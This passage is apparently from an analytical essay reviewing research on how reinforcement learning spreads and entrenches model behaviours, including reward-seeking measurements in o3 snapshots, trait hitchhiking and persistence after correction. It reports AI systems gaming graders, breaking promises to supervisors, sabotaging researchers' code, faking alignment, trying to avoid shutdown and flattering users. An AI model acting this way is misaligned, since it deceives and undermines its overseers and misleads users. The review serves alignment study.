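Tone may account for some of the rest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of contests and negative ones in 78%. When they also controlled for tone and emojis, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Emojis had almost no effect on votes, so Maverick's emoticons probably did little to raise its score.

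These votes come from real users, and they fit the experiments in which people gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their behaviour. But friendliness is different from flattery, and the analysis is observational. Better models may also write more cheerfully. A long answer may win because it explains more, and if so, controlling for length removes some real quality along with the padding.

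The corrections also cover only the features that someone thought to include. A developer who selects models by the style-controlled score gains little from extra length, but could still gain from an enthusiastic tone until LMArena controls for that too. The experiment in which a length penalty led to overconfidence suggests that training can shift a model from a penalised feature to an unpenalised one without anyone intending it.

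## Experiments on whether the behaviour lasts and spreads

ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after the personality that had encouraged the habit was gone, but OpenAI had no comparison run to show why. Researchers can get clearer evidence by deliberately giving a model a habit, or by comparing snapshots from one training run. They can then apply the four tests of durability: whether the behaviour appears without the original prompt or critic, appears on other tasks, persists despite contrary instructions and survives later training.

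### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through specially written documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones whose automatic checks a model could fool. The critic was a program that rewarded code for passing the checks, even if it didn't solve the problem.

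The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that no check had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study. This meets the second test more clearly than the simulated prosecutors' fabrications did, because those carried over only to other persuasion tasks.

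MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it acted through tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed this. Safety training on more varied prompts worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

In some runs, the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Since the model earned reward for the same cheating with or without this framing, the reward alone can't explain the spread. However, a later paper by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes inoculation as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

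The documents about cheating and the choice of vulnerable tasks made cheating likely. The experiment therefore shows what can follow once a model learns to cheat, but provides little evidence of how often models learn to cheat during ordinary training.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that behaviour spread in a similar way after training without a critic. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several smaller models on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the grading method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a short function. The models then exploited graders in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice, fantasised about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

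Imitating examples of cheating can therefore be enough to make the behaviour spread. In the Anthropic experiment, the critic may have mattered mainly because it led the model to produce many such examples and learn from them. But the examples in *School of Reward Hacks* were all about grading, so we can't tell from the result whether the models had learned to pursue scores or to act like a cheat in general.

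### Whose preference the model follows

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to directly measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the critic that scores its output) rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a grader usually rewards what users want, and in those cases a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the users.

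They solved this by making the grader's and users' preferences conflict. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second set of documents reversed the preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. The documents described these preferences but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

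Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but models may disbelieve such a prompt or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognising such a prompt as a test and submitting code in the users' style.

The measure compares the two copies:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = log(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is the share of answers with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the share when the grader prefers single ones. The gap is the log-odds of R₁ minus the log-odds of R₂. If R₁ is 80% and R₂ is 30%, the gap is 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.2. A positive gap means that the model uses double quotation marks more often when the grader prefers them than when it prefers single ones.

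The experiment depends on the parties disagreeing. In an earlier version, each set of documents described only one party, and the models inferred what the others wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the party each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. I therefore trust changes in the gap during training more than whether any single gap is positive.

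### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers set up conflicts over coding style between each pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. With six pairs, three style features and two directions for each conflict, they fine-tuned 36 copies of every snapshot.

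On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the model had only become better at absorbing documents, it should have responded more strongly to all the parties. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

A second experiment concerned honesty. The documents now described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, then either keep its word or break it to finish the task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

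| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Changing the documents doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early snapshot and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late one. The late snapshot was also much more sensitive to the documents than the early one on a task that included an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

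The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it was given any of the documents, so the 87% does not reflect dishonesty that they created. Documents in favour of completion left its behaviour roughly unchanged, while documents in favour of honesty removed most of the promise-breaking. The early snapshot broke fewer promises after being given either set, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

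### A goal or a habit

These results rule out the simplest kind of habit, since a model that was only used to writing double quotation marks would not switch to single ones after reading that the grader preferred them. But a more flexible habit, such as "on coding tasks, recall what graders look for and do it", would produce the same switch and might never operate outside tasks that resemble the training.

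Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. Their measure does not distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The evidence therefore supports the claim that behaviour came to depend on beliefs about the critic, but it doesn't establish a general goal of pleasing the critic.

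Other observations provide a little more evidence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number while a block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late snapshot disregarded the user's request. This resembles the third test, withstanding contrary instructions, and the debate experiment in which reward overrode a prompt to give wrong answers. However, the researchers selected this transcript because it was striking.

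Evidence from inside a model is more direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represents the grader. Steering the model against that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So the model was using information about the grader to earn reward, at least during training.

Højmark and colleagues also applied their measure to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Learning only a few tricks for passing tests would not explain why the models moved closer to the grader's preferred formatting, so the training seems to have taught something broader.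 The extent of this evidently depends on the model or its training.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

A critic can strengthen a trait without rewarding it if the trait tends to appear in outputs that score highly for another reason. This happened in the alignment tampering experiment, where the word "AI" was linked to quality. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

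Let s be the amount of a trait in an output, such as 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other, and let T be its average over everything the model produces. One training update changes the probability of each output by a factor ω, so an output with ω = 1.1 becomes 10% more likely. The new average is the old average of ω · s. Because probabilities must still add up to 1, ω itself averages 1, and subtracting the old average of s leaves a covariance:

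change in T = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.08 and of every other answer by 0.98. The flattering share becomes 0.2 × 1.08 = 21.6%. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.08 − 0.98) = 0.016, which is the same increase of 1.6 percentage points. The calculation is the same whatever made flattering answers more likely.

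The full equation has a second term, the average of ω · Δs, for traits whose measurement changes during training. The term is zero for flattery, because a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. It can be nonzero when researchers measure a trait through the model's internal activity, because an update may change how the model represents the same sentence.

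Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A trait spread if it tended to occur in high-quality answers and declined if it tended to occur in poor ones, although the reward was the same in every case. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When hints are usually right, following them usually leads to the correct answer, so training could teach a model to follow them even though agreement itself isn't rewarded. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with two different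 wrong hints each, and checked how far its answers moved towards the hinted option. The sum of the estimated covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

That agreement is not very surprising, because the equation is true by algebra. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so the equation can only account for a change after it has happened. The experiment does show that researchers can estimate the terms from a manageable number of samples, which would let developers check many traits at every stage of training. But the equation does not explain why an update on coding tasks would alter the probability of an answer about something else. Developers can use it to detect such spread only if they measure the trait on those other tasks.

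### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, the diversity of the training. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is diverse enough.

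A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can earn reward through a trick that works in only one environment, or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Relative to the model's ordinary behaviour, the trick starts at odds of 1 to 100 and the general strategy at 1 to 10,000. Each update multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.01 if that strategy earned reward.

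| Training | Odds of a trick in its own environment | Odds of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 updates in one environment | 210 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 updates in each of 100 environments | 1 to 91 | 2.1 to 1 |

In the first case, the trick accounts for about 99% of the model's behaviour. In the second, each trick gets only ten updates, while the general strategy benefits from all 1,000 and accounts for about two-thirds of the behaviour.

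The example assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment transfers fully to the rest. If it transfers poorly, the general strategy loses much of its advantage. Solving the tasks properly also works across environments, so variety favours reward-seeking over it only if reward-seeking scores at least as well. Graders that are hard to fool would therefore still matter in a varied training programme.

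The o3 results fit this hypothesis but don't test it, because the snapshots had received different amounts of training. A proper test would hold the number of updates fixed and change only the number of environments.

### Whether correction removes a disposition

The fourth test, survival of later training, has the thinnest evidence. The best result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training corrected a model's conversations but left its agentic behaviour largely unchanged. In terms of the Price equation, training on chat prompts lowered the probability of bad answers to those prompts, but ω apparently stayed close to 1 for bad actions on agentic tasks.

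Correction can also be slow when nearly all of a model's answers share a trait, as with the emphatic answers described earlier. Developers can speed it up by supplying good examples from another source instead of relying on the model to produce them.

Developers usually correct an unwanted strategy by adding training situations in which it earns less than the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the new grader rewards will earn full reward there too. Training would then change the model's beliefs about graders but leave the reward-seeking in place.

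A habit that seems to be gone may also return when the original incentive does. To measure relapse, researchers could correct a sycophantic model, train it again with the reward that made it sycophantic, and count the updates it needs to reach the old level. They should compare this count with the number needed by the model from before the first loop, allowing for different starting points. Suppose the original model flattered users in 5% of answers and the corrected one does so in 1%. If each update adds the same amount to the log-odds of flattery, the log-odds must rise by 2.9 for the original model to reach 50% and by 4.6 for the corrected one. A corrected model that kept none of the old disposition should then need about 56% more updates. If it needs fewer than the original did, the correction suppressed the habit without removing what supported it.

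The order of training could also matter. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence. They covered over 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar test environments. A similar experiment on stylistic habits could show whether it matters if safety training comes before or after the loop that creates them.

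### Three accounts of persistence

A behaviour that outlasts its critic may be a narrow habit. Such a habit can be described as what *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) calls a cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. Training strengthens the pattern, and it operates wherever the context is similar enough. The goblins look like this kind of habit, since they spread beyond one personality without any reported change in the model's honesty or aims.

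On another account, training changes the model's persona, the character that its answers express. Text written by people contains many characters who cheat, and those characters tend to have other faults. A model that learns to cheat could pick up those faults too. This explains why the misbehaviour in the Anthropic experiment and *School of Reward Hacks* was so varied, and why permission to cheat helped, since doing something with permission implies little about a person's character.

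Finally, the model may have learned to aim for a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and doesn't require extra reasoning about how to achieve something else. The same argument applies to other motivations that training could favour, so a test with questions only about graders might miss some of them.

The accounts make different predictions:

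| What researchers change | Narrow habit | Changed persona | Aim of scoring well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes very unlike the training | The behaviour fades | Related faults appear | The result depends on whether the model expects a grader |
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards the opposite | Little changes | Little changes | The behaviour reverses |
| The training prompt permits the behaviour | The habit still forms | Wider faults shrink | Wider faults may shrink |

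The last row does little to distinguish the second account from the third, because both predict that permission to cheat will help. Højmark and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by reducing the difference between what developers intend and what the grader rewards. If the prompt allows cheating, a model can cheat without learning to put the grader ahead of its developers.

Changing the model's beliefs about the grader is more informative. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise in only 9% of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed dishonest persona. The wider misbehaviour in the Anthropic experiment supports the persona explanation, because helping a malicious user would earn nothing from a grader that checks code, unless the model badly misjudged what graders reward.

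Researchers could settle some of this by combining the two experiments. They would first train a model to cheat, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, and confirm that it also sabotages code. They would then fine-tune copies on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty, a grader that rewards completion at all costs, or no grader at all. If the sabotage stops only in the copies trained on the honesty documents, that would suggest the model aims to score well. If it continues at the same rate in every copy, a changed persona is more likely. If the model has learned only a narrow habit, every copy would still cheat on code but rarely misbehave elsewhere.

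The test tasks would have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises the test may treat the evaluator as another grader, regardless of what it learned from the documents. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.
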